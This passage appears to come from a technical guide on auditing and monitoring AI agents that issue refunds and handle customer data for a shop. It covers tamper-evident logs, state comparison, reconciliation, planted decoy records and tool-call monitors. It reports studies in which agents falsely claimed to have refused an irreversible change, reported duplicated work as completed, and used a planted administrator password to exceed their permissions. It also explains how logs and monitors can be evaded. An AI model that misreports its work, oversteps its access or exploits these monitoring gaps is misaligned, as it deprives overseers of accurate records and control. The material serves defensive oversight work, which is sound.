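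OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover the agent as a whole. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that the agent's identifier, name and version show which software ran, but not who authorised it to act or under what limits. The shop can add fields for these, but other companies' tools won't recognise them.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including details of tool calls in 1.38 and conventions for MCP in 1.39. OpenTelemetry moved this work to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang (2026) reports that, as of 21 August, the repository still labelled the conventions "Development" and had no official release. Operators who adopt them now should store the version number with each record, because a search for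 current field names may miss records that use older ones.

### Shared credentials

Even a complete service log doesn't show who acted if several users share one credential. Suppose the agent, two employees and a nightly program all use the shop's payment key. At 02:14 the payment log shows a 200-euro refund made with the shared key, but the refund isn't in any agent trace. The agent may have made it and the harness may have failed to record it or lost the entry, or one of the other users may have made it.

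Zhao's example has the same problem. A mail gateway, the server through which all outgoing mail passes, shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. The log's valid digital signature doesn't establish who sent the fourth email, because an employee could also have used the account. Identifying the sender requires another record, such as the identity of the program that connected to the gateway. A later section covers the OpenAI incident of July 2026, which also involved shared credentials.

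Giving the agent its own key would rule out the employees and the nightly program, provided that none of them can read it. The key would not show which of the agent's sessions made a request, and several may be running at once. To identify the session, the harness can pass a session number with every request or obtain a short-lived credential for each session. Zhao's sample record lists the agent's version, the user it acted for and the number of the permission it used, which an investigator can look up on the server that issued it.

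Giving an agent its own key helps identify its actions only if the agent uses that key. The PocketOS agent used a token from an unrelated file, so a log that identified callers only by token would have pointed to whatever program normally used that token to manage web domains. If the operating system recorded which program opened the file, that record would have been better evidence.

### Protecting the log from changes

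An agent with a command line can often edit or delete files on its own computer, including its log. The operator should therefore send each entry to another machine as soon as it is written. Storage on that machine should be append-only, meaning it accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes or deletions. Zhang, Yang and Xu use this arrangement in their monitoring system, where agents can send entries to an isolated store but can't read or modify what it holds. An agent that misbehaves can't remove entries the store has already received, but it may still send false ones, and an administrator of the store may be able to turn the protection off.

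Hash chaining makes later changes visible. A hash function converts any data into a short fingerprint, and changing the data almost always changes the fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i-1), e(i))

Here e(i) is log entry number i, h(i) is its fingerprint, and H is the hash function. A toy version of H, simple enough to check by hand, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the refund amount and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed value of 100.

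| Entry | Refund in euros | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 7 × 100 + 80 = 780 | 780 |
| 2 | 200 | 7 × 780 + 200 = 5,660 | 660 |
| 3 | 45 | 7 × 660 + 45 = 4,665 | 665 |

Suppose somebody changes entry 2 from 200 euros to 20. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 780 + 20 = 5,480, which gives a fingerprint of 480, but the log contains 660. If the forger replaces 660 with 480, entry 3's fingerprint no longer matches, because 7 × 480 + 45 = 3,405 gives 405 instead of 665. To hide the change, the forger would have to recalculate every fingerprint from entry 2 to the end of the log.

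The toy function is far too weak for real use because a refund of 1,200 euros would give the same fingerprint as one of 200. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints and for which nobody has publicly shown two inputs with the same fingerprint. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes an IETF draft for agent logs that uses SHA-256 chains and optional digital signatures.

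Anyone with full control of the log can still rewrite it, because the function is public. After the forger changes the last two fingerprints to 480 and 405, the chain is consistent again. Deleting entry 3 leaves a shorter chain that is also consistent. The usual protection is an anchor, a copy of the latest fingerprint that somebody else keeps. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions from a separate machine, provides the latest fingerprint so that an operator can save it in storage that blocks deletion. A saved copy of 665 would expose both forgeries.

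How often to save a copy depends on how much of the record the operator is willing to lose. If the shop saves one only at midnight, an intruder at 11 p.m. can rewrite the whole day's record undetected. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, suggests saving a copy after every privileged action in a high-risk system and after each mission in a low-risk simulator.

Who keeps the copy also matters. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an auditor must still trust an operator who runs the append-only log on the operator's own systems. If a shop only wants to know what its agent did, a log run by another team under separate credentials may be enough. To answer a customer who accuses the shop of changing the record, an outside party needs to hold the copy.

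### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain protects only the records written to it, whether or not they are true. To test this, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding harness aider, then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a model reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times because the false records had not changed since the harness wrote them.

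Zhao argues in general terms that no better seal can fix the omissions. If an agent makes permitted refunds and a forbidden one that the harness doesn't record, the log is the same, including every fingerprint and signature, as if it had made only the permitted ones. A method that reads only the log can't distinguish these cases, so it can't establish that all refunds followed the rules. Zhao assumes that the agent's side can omit events and doesn't estimate how often this happens. An operator with strong evidence that the harness records everything may accept the risk, but the SWE-agent runs are a reason to ask for that evidence.

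Close reading also misses many alterations. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records in one place and gave readers both the altered and the original versions. A Claude Sonnet 5 reader flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the originals as altered. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the originals. These rates apply to careful forgeries, because the researchers had refined the changes until a strong model could not pick the altered copy from a pair.

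A record kept outside the harness was much more effective. The researchers' test environment kept its own list of the messages between the harness and the model and of the programs that ran. In a test whose rules the researchers had fixed in advance, comparing this list with the harness's record exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The model provider's stored copy of the messages matched the list exactly. The shop could get a similar record by sending all model traffic through a separate server that logs it, and could ask its model provider what copies the provider keeps. Even then, only the payment system's log can confirm whether a payment went through.

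### Recording decisions about the agent

The record of a single call doesn't show why the agent was configured as it was. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) proposes a log that also covers the model's training, tests, release and later changes. Human decisions go into the same log as technical events. An approval, for example, is recorded with the person responsible, their reasons, the version it covers and any conditions.

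For the shop, such a log might show that on 3 March a manager approved new instructions telling the agent to close complaints faster. If refunds without an order lookup started to rise on 4 March, the investigator would have a likely cause. Ojewale and colleagues stress that their log establishes the order of events but not whether one caused another.

They also built a small open-source Python library. It records training runs, datasets and requests to a deployed model, and a command-line program lets managers enter approvals and exceptions. A verification function recalculates the hash chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match. The library has no ready-made component for recording an agent's tool calls, so the shop would have to use the library's general logging function.

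The evidence for the framework is a working prototype and two invented scenarios, a bank's mortgage assistant and a hospital's note-writing program. The paper describes the extra load on a system as modest but gives no measurements of speed or storage. It reports no trial in a working organisation and no test of whether investigators reach better conclusions with the log, leaving both to future research. It claims that recalculating the chain would reveal a shortened log, which is true only if the auditor knows from another source where the log should end.

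### Storage, personal data and secrets

Storage costs the shop little. If each record takes 5 kilobytes, 20,000 calls a day produce 100 megabytes, or about 37 gigabytes a year. Saving everything the model read before each call takes much more space, because the harness sends most of the conversation again at every step. At 40 kilobytes per call, this comes to about 290 gigabytes a year, which still fits on a laptop. The harness can reduce this by storing each message once and referring to it by number. Finding a record among more than seven million a year is harder than storing them, so the shop will need searches and automatic rules, which a later section covers.

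Privacy is the more serious problem. Customers write about their addresses, their money and sometimes their health, and a full trace copies all of it. The log also becomes a target for thieves, especially if it contains passwords or keys. The harness should remove known secrets before an entry leaves the machine and record only the number of the key it used. It should also leave out the export tool's full result, which contains every customer's record. The number of rows, the file's fingerprint and where the agent saved it are enough to identify the export.

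Ojewale and colleagues advise operators to prefer such descriptive data to raw text and to keep personal content to a minimum. This protects customers, but if the log records only an email's length and time, investigators cannot find an instruction planted in the email. The shop could compromise by storing the raw text separately where few employees can open it, recording every access, and deleting it sooner than the rest of the log.

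The deletion date should allow for the time it takes to discover misuse. According to the shop's effects table, the theft of a customer list may go unnoticed for months. If the shop deletes raw text after 30 days, the email that caused the theft will probably be gone before anyone looks for it.

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the calculation. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating the chain from a fingerprint of the content and storing the encrypted content beside it. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content and adds an entry recording the erasure, and the chain still passes verification. Fingerprints can still leak predictable data, such as phone numbers, because a computer can calculate the fingerprint of every possible number and look for a match. Short personal details therefore need a secret value mixed into the calculation.

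### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the system performs in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period.

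Zhao notes that Article 12 of the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system or who should write them. *Agent Flight Recorder* adds that the article doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. An organisation could therefore have the automatic logs that Article 12 requires and still be unable to show that its agent made no unrecorded payments.

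The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, attributes the difficulties of compliance partly to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The original date was 2 August 2026.
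- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The original date was 2 August 2027.

The standards on logging are not final either. Zhao reports that, as of September 2026, the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

These duties probably do not apply to the shop's agent, because answering complaints and refunding purchases are not listed as high-risk uses. The logging duties would probably apply from December 2027 to an agent that ranked the shop's job applicants.

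## Checking what changed in the systems the agent touched

The shop's log grows by more than seven million tool calls a year, nearly all of them harmless. An operator can find many of the harmful ones without reading the calls, by looking at the data the agent left behind. An outcome check compares a system's state after the agent finishes to the state it should be in, regardless of the steps the agent took.

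The check therefore doesn't depend on the agent's own account, which can be badly wrong. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) gave agents a task in which they had to stop until a review board approved an irreversible change. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the change but declared that it had refused, so anyone who read only the conversation would have counted those runs as safe. Three other models did this in just 1 of their 21 damaging runs, so the false refusals seem peculiar to that model. Agents more often fail to notice the damage. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), tools were made to fail partway through a task, and agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs in which they had carried out an action twice.

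A tool's reply can be wrong too. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) cites MedAgentBench, a simulated health-record system for testing agents. Its harness checks the format of a write request and reports success, but the request never reaches the records. Reading the records afterward would show that nothing had been added.

### Comparing the state before and after

The simplest outcome check compares a copy of the data taken before the agent starts with one taken when it finishes. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of work in office software, sorts the differences into inserted, deleted and updated rows. It identifies updated rows by their primary key, the identifier that stays the same when other fields change. It then compares the differences with the changes the task should have caused.

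Suppose the shop does this for the customer with the broken kettle.

| Change | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| New refund of 80 euros on order 4471 | Yes | Yes |
| Order 4471 marked "refunded" | Yes | Yes |
| Email to the customer | Yes | No |
| New refund of 80 euros on order 4417 | No | Yes |

The missing email means that the agent didn't finish its work. After the operator subtracts the expected changes, only the refund on order 4417 remains, and that is the change to investigate. A check only for whether the customer got her money would have passed this session.

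Some fields differ after every session for harmless reasons. Khurdi replayed identical runs from fresh databases, found that only the columns holding clock times varied, and left such columns out of the comparison. Any other change counted as damage unless the task allowed it. Excluding a column means the comparison will miss any wrong value in it.

The copies should cover more than business data. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, compared user accounts, access rights and settings as well as rows in nine kinds of database. They also caused known damage in each database and confirmed that the comparison detected it. An operator can do the same in a test copy to find out whether the comparison silently skips a table, because it would then show no changes there even if the agent had made some.

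### How benchmarks check for side effects

Agent benchmarks adopted state comparison because researchers can't list every acceptable sequence of tool calls. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that many sequences may be correct as long as they lead to the same target state.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an influential early example, uses a language model to play a customer of a shop or an airline. It specifies the database changes that each task should produce. A run passes only if the final database exactly matches the result of those changes and the agent has told the customer everything she needed to know, so an extra write fails the run. The researchers point out that a pass doesn't prove the agent behaved properly. It may have returned an item without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the rules but leaves the same database.

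AppWorld, also from 2024, simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail and the payment service Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld's 750 tasks run on 101 database tables, and people wrote the tests that the final state must pass. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents under attack, using 629 cases in which text from a tool contains planted instructions. One function uses the agent's answer and the state before and after the run to check whether the agent did the user's task. Another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for example whether money went to the attacker's account. The second function checks only for that goal, so it doesn't count other damage from the same attack.

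More recent benchmarks measure unrequested changes directly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a set of permitted writes. A program extracts every successful write from the agent's trace and calculates:

unauthorised writes = writes made − (writes the user authorised + routine bookkeeping writes)

The program also replays the writes on the starting data to check whether the agent reached its goal. Many tasks contain a trap. For example, moving one meeting may send new invitations to outside partners, or a customer's email may be linked to an internal ticket that the agent has no permission to edit.

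Agents made unauthorised writes in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that met the goal. The second figure includes runs from 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where the only correct response was to ask a question but the scoring counted the goal as met whatever the agent did. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorised write (uncertainty range 2.2 to 6.4 percent). Across all tasks, the rate of unauthorised writes ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two models completed similar shares of their tasks.

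The test is even simpler when a question calls for no change, because any write is then unrequested. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports such writes in 9 of 465 tasks for an agent with a command line and 2 of 466 for one with ready-made tools. The shop could apply this test to live sessions. If a customer only asks where her parcel is, the payment records should not change.

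A narrower check can miss a lot of damage. In Khurdi's study, three models caused damage in 20 runs of the task with the review board, and the benchmark's original checker scored 18 of those runs as successes. It checked only the status of the change and whether an incident had reopened, so it missed the agents' edits to descriptions, plans and notes.

The study also repeated 20 tasks between 8 and 32 times with each of nine models. No model damaged data on every run of any task. Claude Opus 4.6 damaged data on one task, in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run of that task would have shown no damage 84 percent of the time. At that rate, a tester needs about 18 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the damage at least once. Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke damage, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary work. But they are a good reason to check live sessions too, even when tests before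 release found no damage.

### Reconciling refunds with returns

Unlike a benchmark's designers, who know what each task should change, the shop doesn't know in advance what 2,000 customers a day will ask for. However, other systems often hold an independent record of what should have happened. Reconciliation compares two independent records of the same events.

Suppose that one day the payment provider lists 143 refunds for returned goods, worth 5,440 euros. The warehouse scans every parcel that comes back, and its scans match 140 of those refunds, worth 4,900 euros. The other three, worth 540 euros in total, have no matching return. Each was for 180 euros, below the 200-euro limit, and came with a real order number and a plausible reason. Checking each refund call by itself would not have caught them, because the problem appears only when the refunds are compared with the warehouse's records.

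The shop should use order numbers to match each refund to a return, because totals can agree by accident. If the agent pays a stranger 180 euros and fails to refund a customer the same amount, the day's totals are correct despite the two errors. Checking that every refund has a return and every return has a refund finds both. Comparing the amounts also catches a refund of 180 euros on an item that cost 18.

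An unmatched refund doesn't prove misuse, because the shop may have paid as soon as the customer posted the parcel, or a warehouse worker may have missed a scan. If parcels take up to ten days to come back, the shop can wait ten days and then investigate the refunds that are still unmatched. This delays detection, but the shop can check the largest refunds immediately.

The method works only if the agent can't write both records. If the agent could mark an order as returned, one mistake would produce both a refund and a matching return record. The shop also needs a different comparison for each reason it gives refunds. For parcels that never arrived, it can use the carrier's delivery records. If a customer is allowed to keep a broken kettle, the only evidence may be her message and perhaps a photograph, so an employee would have to review a sample of these refunds by hand.

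### Invariants

Some conditions, which programmers call invariants, should hold no matter what customers ask for. A program can test most invariants in seconds, without knowing what any session was for.

| Invariant | Misuse that breaks it | Misuse that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds on an order never exceed the amount paid | Refunding the same order twice in full | Refunding the wrong order once |
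| The number of customer records falls only when an employee approves a deletion | Deleting old customers to save space | Overwriting their addresses |
| Yesterday's balance plus income minus recorded payments equals today's balance | A payment missing from the shop's books | An unjustified refund that the books include |
| Only the three people on an approved list are administrators | Creating a new administrator | Using an existing administrator's password |

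Counting rows is a good way to catch repeated actions. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, took correct solutions to 48 AppWorld tasks and repeated the last write. In one task, the agent must request payment from each coworker who hasn't paid for a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. A run that sent one of them twice also passed, because the tests matched requests to coworkers by name without counting them. AppWorld accepted confirmed duplicates in six tasks. When Abrich added a count to the tests, they rejected all six duplicates and still passed all six correct runs. He looked for weak points in the tests before choosing his edits, so six in 48 is not an estimate of how often such gaps occur.

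Checking a balance can reveal a repeated action without counting the actions. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes an agent that processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply was fine, and it had called the right tools in the right order. The error appeared only in the customer's loyalty points, which were 310 instead of 155.

The list of administrators needs its own check after a repair. Kaya and colleagues scripted a mistake that created an extra administrator account, then restored the data from backup. A full restore of PostgreSQL removed the account, but it survived on MySQL and MariaDB because the backup covered the application's data but not the table of users. On those two systems, an operator who checked only whether the lost orders were back would have left the account in place.

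Counts and balances don't reveal changes that don't affect the total. In one of Khurdi's runs, an agent reassigned 189 support cases that it had no reason to touch. The number of cases stayed the same, so only a comparison of their contents could show the error.

### Planted records

State comparison can't detect disclosure, because disclosure leaves the data unchanged. Kaya and colleagues planned to count leaks of protected rows but never built that part of their scoring program. To detect data theft, operators can plant fake records, which security specialists call honeytokens. *Mirage* (2010) describes the older practice of adding invented people to databases of personal information and raising an alarm when anyone opens their records. The shop could add invented customers, each with an email address that appears nowhere else. A message from a stranger to one of those addresses suggests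 that somebody has a copy of the customer list. *PHANTOM* (2026) stresses that this signal works even if nobody noticed the theft.

Suppose 20 of the shop's 100,000 customer records are planted and a leak contains 1,000 records picked at random. Each planted record then has a 1 percent chance of being in the leak and a 99 percent chance of staying out. The chance that all 20 stay out is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82 percent, which leaves an 18 percent chance that the leak contains at least one. In general, with N records of which k are planted and n leak:

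chance of at least one planted record ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

The shop gets an alert only when someone uses the planted record, not when it is stolen. If the thief writes to one in ten of the stolen addresses, also chosen at random, the chance of an alert is much lower.

| Records leaked | Leak contains a planted record | Thief also writes to a planted address |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 2% |
| 20,000 | 99% | 33% |
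| 100,000 | 100% | 88% |

To raise the 18 percent to 95 percent, the shop would need about 300 planted records. Even then, it would almost never detect a single customer's address being disclosed to the wrong person, which is probably the more common accident.

The calculation assumes that the leak is random and that the thief can't recognise the fakes. An agent that exports only customers with recent complaints will miss invented customers who never complain. Fakes that follow one pattern are easier to find. *PHANTOM* tested decoys against three simulated scanners, which flagged 39.1 percent of those made from templates and 13 percent of those tailored to an organisation. The shop must also keep its own newsletter and backups from setting off the alarm.

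Planting a higher proportion of fake records can work very well. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, describes an experiment in which students played bankers and could earn more by improperly passing customers to a private lender. When 20 percent of the listed applications were fake, the researchers detected all the misused loans. That proportion is a thousand times the shop's, and few businesses could make a fifth of their customer records fake.

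The calculation for planted passwords is slightly different because a thief may need only one password. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the chance of detection as the planted share of all visible passwords, reduced to account for the detector's misses. If four passwords are real and one is planted, a thief who takes one at random sets off the alarm at most 20 percent of the time.

An operator can plant a password that opens nothing and raises an alert when anyone tries it. This can catch an agent that oversteps its permissions, even without an attacker. Kaya and colleagues tested agents that had restricted accounts by leaving a working administrator password in a database table. Agents used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly to make a change that their own account didn't allow. Few agents came across it, but Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which that model found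 it. These were small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Shared data and late effects

Benchmarks give each run its own database, so the agent made every change. At the shop, employees and other sessions change the same tables all day, so comparing copies taken five minutes apart will show their changes too. The operator can sort the changes by the credential and session number in the service's log, then look for any that can't be traced to a known session or employee.

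Comparing two copies also misses anything the agent did and then undid. If it creates an administrator account at 10:05 and deletes it at 10:40, the copies from 10:00 and 11:00 are identical, though someone may have used the account in between. Li therefore graded agents against a ledger of every completed action and counted a double charge even if the agent later refunded it. Many databases can keep a similar history of changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* avoids the problem by taking the writes from the trace, but a trace can be incomplete, and it doesn't show changes that the called system then makes by itself.

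Timing is a harder problem. In Li's experiments, some requests appeared to fail but took effect 90 seconds later. Agents that checked straight away found nothing and tried again. Even the strongest models duplicated the action in 56 percent of these runs, compared with 0.5 percent when the original had taken effect before they checked. Li also proves that no amount of checking can rule out duplicates unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. If the operator's comparison runs as soon as the session ends, it can likewise miss a refund that arrives two minutes later.

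If the shop waits too long to compare, it may no longer be able to undo a deletion. ClickHouse, one of the databases that Kaya and colleagues tested, lets users restore a dropped table for only 480 seconds by default. The shop should therefore compare once when the session ends and again the next day for late arrivals. The first comparison should include settings, because if an agent shortens the period for which a system keeps old orders, the changed setting may be visible before the system deletes anything.

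### Tasks with several acceptable results

A customer whose kettle arrived late and scratched might reasonably get 20 euros, a new kettle or only an apology, so state comparison has no single correct result to check against. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by rewriting their tasks until only one outcome was possible, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to find remaining ambiguities. Operators of live systems can't remove ambiguity by rewriting tasks, because they don't control what customers want.

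People also disagree about the boundary. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three outside reviewers judged disputed writes. A clear majority formed on 78 writes and agreed with the program on 72 of them, but on others the reviewers reached no majority. The benchmark's headline rate depends on where the boundary is drawn, and falls from 15.2 to 7.6 percent if only writes visible to outsiders count.

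*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives reviewers questions instead of one correct answer: how vague the request was, whether the agent could reverse its actions, and which changes a reasonable user would expect to find afterwards. An instruction to "fix the build" permits more changes than an instruction to fix a particular test. Crossing an explicit limit counts against the agent, and so do small unrequested changes that add up.

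The shop can set a range of permitted changes for each kind of request. A complaint about a damaged item might allow one refund on that customer's order, up to the price she paid, and emails to her address only. The shop can check this automatically, and the refund on order 4417 would fail that check. A full refund for a kettle that was never damaged would still pass, so the shop also has to examine the session that led to the refund.

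## Monitoring tool calls as they happen

A session's records might show that the agent refunded an undamaged kettle without asking for a photograph. The shop needs a monitor to notice this, or to stop an export of customer data before the file leaves the company. A monitor is a rule, statistic or model that reads the agent's records and raises alerts. If the harness holds each call until the monitor responds, the monitor can also block the call. Holding calls delays the agent, so the shop might hold only refunds, emails and exports, and let lookups through.

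A monitor's recall is the share of real misuse it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless activity it flags. Judging how well a monitor works requires both, because flagging every call would give it perfect recall but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

### Rules on single calls

The simplest monitor tests each call against fixed conditions. The shop could start with these:

- Block any refund above 200 euros, in case the harness fails to enforce the limit.
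- Hold any export of more than one customer's record until an employee approves it.
- Raise an alert for any email to an address other than the logged-in customer's.

Such rules run in milliseconds, cost almost nothing to run and always give the same result for the same call. The rule on exports would stop the theft of the customer list at the first step. Under the assumption in the shop's effects table, the theft would go unnoticed until defrauded customers discovered it months later.

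Rules can also check what a tool returns. In their paper on system-level threat monitoring, Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest checking tool results for unexpected fields, wrong data types and oversized text. For example, the order system's status field should contain a short value such as "delivered". If it contains a paragraph of commands, somebody may have planted them, and the shop can find out before the agent acts on them. This check doesn't help with customers' messages, where a paragraph of text is normal.

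A useful rule often needs information that the call doesn't contain. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a monitor that looks up whether a destination is public or private before the company's coding agent uploads code there, because the same command can be routine or a leak. The shop's email rule also has to look up the customer's address, preferably in a record that the agent can't edit.

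Rules that check one call at a time miss misuse that looks like ordinary work, such as the earlier 180-euro refunds for goods that were never returned. The shop could lower the limit to 50 euros, but employees would then have to approve a large share of its 200 daily refunds.

Exceptions can also make a rule useless. Users of Claude Code can write rules that let chosen commands run without approval, and Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had done so by June 2026. It reports that 5 percent allowed every command and another 43 percent allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code. Allowing an interpreter therefore has nearly the same effect as allowing every command. Claude Code now ignores these broad exceptions while its automatic monitor is on.

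### Rules on sequences

A sequence rule tests a pending call together with earlier events in the same session. For example, it can take into account whose data the agent read before writing an email, which a rule that tests the email alone can't do.

Suppose the shop raises an alert when the agent is about to email one customer after reading another customer's data.

| Time | Call | Stored by the monitor | Alert |
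|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Look up order 4471, placed by customer C-310 | Data read: C-310 | No |
| 10:03 | Look up order 4417, placed by customer C-977 | Data read: C-310 and C-977 | No |
| 10:05 | Send an email to C-310 | Data read: C-310 and C-977 | Yes |

The alert is correct if the email contains C-977's address. It is a false alarm if the agent noticed that it had swapped two digits and used only the right order. The monitor could search the email for C-977's name and address, which would remove many false alarms but miss a leak that was worded differently.

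The information in the third column is the monitor's state. Every call needs a session number, and the monitor must store the state where the agent can't change it. The operator also has to decide how long to keep it. A fraudster who returns under different names starts a new session each time, so to catch this the shop would have to add up refunds by payment card or delivery address over several months.

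What the monitor stores also matters. In the earlier example of slow escalation, the agent refunded 15, 30 and then 120 euros because of one unverified claim. The total is 165 euros, so a 200-euro limit on the whole session would not catch these refunds. An alert at the third refund would, but it would also flag an honest customer with three broken items.

A monitor can lose track of what the user authorised when one agent delegates work to another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a helper agent receives the main agent's instructions in the place where a user's request would normally appear, so a monitor that reads only the helper's session would treat the whole task as authorised. Claude Code checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. When the helper finishes, the monitor reviews everything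 the helper did, because text the helper read while working may have redirected it.

Blocked calls are also worth counting, because each one is a near miss, and several in one session suggest that the agent keeps working toward something the user doesn't want. When Claude Code's monitor blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and escalates to a person.

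Monitoring tool calls as they happen matters more in long sessions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when an internal model worked alone for long periods, individually acceptable steps could add up to an unwanted result. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it.

Sequence rules, like the engineers' worksheet, cover only combinations that somebody thought of. The shop's rule about other customers' data would not trigger if the agent exported the customer list to a shared folder without sending an email.

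### Comparison with normal behaviour

A statistical monitor measures what the agent usually does and raises an alert when a measurement moves too far from its usual range, so it doesn't need a description of the harm.

If each of the shop's 2,000 daily sessions has a 10 percent chance of ending in a refund, the shop issues 200 refunds on an average day. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the daily number typically strays from that average, is

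√(2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 13

A common choice is to raise an alert at three standard deviations from the mean, which here means fewer than about 160 refunds in a day or more than about 240. A fault that adds 50 repeated refunds to an average day would set off the alert, but the 80 unjustified refunds a month from the earlier example would not.

Counting only the refunds issued without an order lookup can reveal much smaller problems than counting all refunds. Suppose the agent normally issues about four such refunds a day, or 2 percent of the total, with a standard deviation of two. A manager then approves instructions to close complaints faster, and the number rises to 20. That is eight standard deviations above normal, even if the total number of refunds hasn't changed.

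Real data vary more than this formula predicts because refunds rise after Christmas and during delivery strikes. The shop can compare each Monday with earlier Mondays, but this requires several weeks of data. If the agent was already misusing a tool during those weeks, the misuse becomes part of the normal range. A new model version may also harmlessly change how the agent uses its tools, and the shop then has to measure the normal range again.

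Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose many measurements of this kind. Their February 2026 paper covers 14 categories of threat, from planted instructions to theft of the model, and lists the routes an attacker could use and the signals an operator could monitor for each. For agents stuck in loops or making floods of calls, they suggest tracking the number of tool calls per request, the cost of each tool and the number of calls waiting to run. They also suggest comparing the cost of serving each user with the usual level and flagging users whose costs rise without more completed tasks. To detect gradual change, they suggest tracking the kinds of request the agent receives and comparing them with a trusted earlier sample.

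The paper also combines signals, such as a large read of sensitive data followed soon by a large transfer out. It gives no recall or false-alarm rates for its signals, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that they work. The shop also couldn't use some of the signals, because they require access to the model's internal numbers.

In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how early statistical detectors can recognise a run that will fail. They gave the detectors the first quarter of each recorded run, then half, three quarters and all of it. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. On 660 runs from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier, no detector reached the researchers' threshold of 0.70 at any of the four points. The detectors' average scores across those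 points ranged from 0.54 to 0.65.

Detectors did better on 376 coding runs, with average scores of up to 0.82, but much of this came from the length of the runs. Failed runs were shorter, and a detector that used only size scored 0.79 after the first quarter of a run. Adding information about how the steps depended on each other made no clear difference. Live monitoring also couldn't identify the end of the first quarter, because the final length isn't known until the run is over.

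A failed task isn't the same as misuse, so these scores don't measure how well a detector would find the shop's bad refunds. But τ-bench is closer to the shop's work than coding is, and the weak results there are a reason not to rely on general measurements of a session. The number of refunds made without a lookup is a better candidate because it is directly connected to a known failure mode.

### A language model as the monitor

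A second language model can read the session and judge whether a pending call makes sense. In the escalation example, the shop would give it the conversation, the tool calls, the refund policy and the pending 120-euro refund. It could flag that the supposed rule about double delivery fees appears only in the customer's message. None of the fixed rules above would catch that, and the shop doesn't have to anticipate the exact false claim. The monitor can't check facts outside the session, such as whether the kettle is broken.

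Claude Code uses this kind of monitor to decide which of the coding agent's actions may proceed. According to Anthropic, fixed rules first allow actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files and editing those in the user's own project. A model checks the rest in two stages. In the first, it gives only a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it checks the action again, this time reasoning step by step before deciding. The published tests show the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms across the two stages.

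| Test | Result measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
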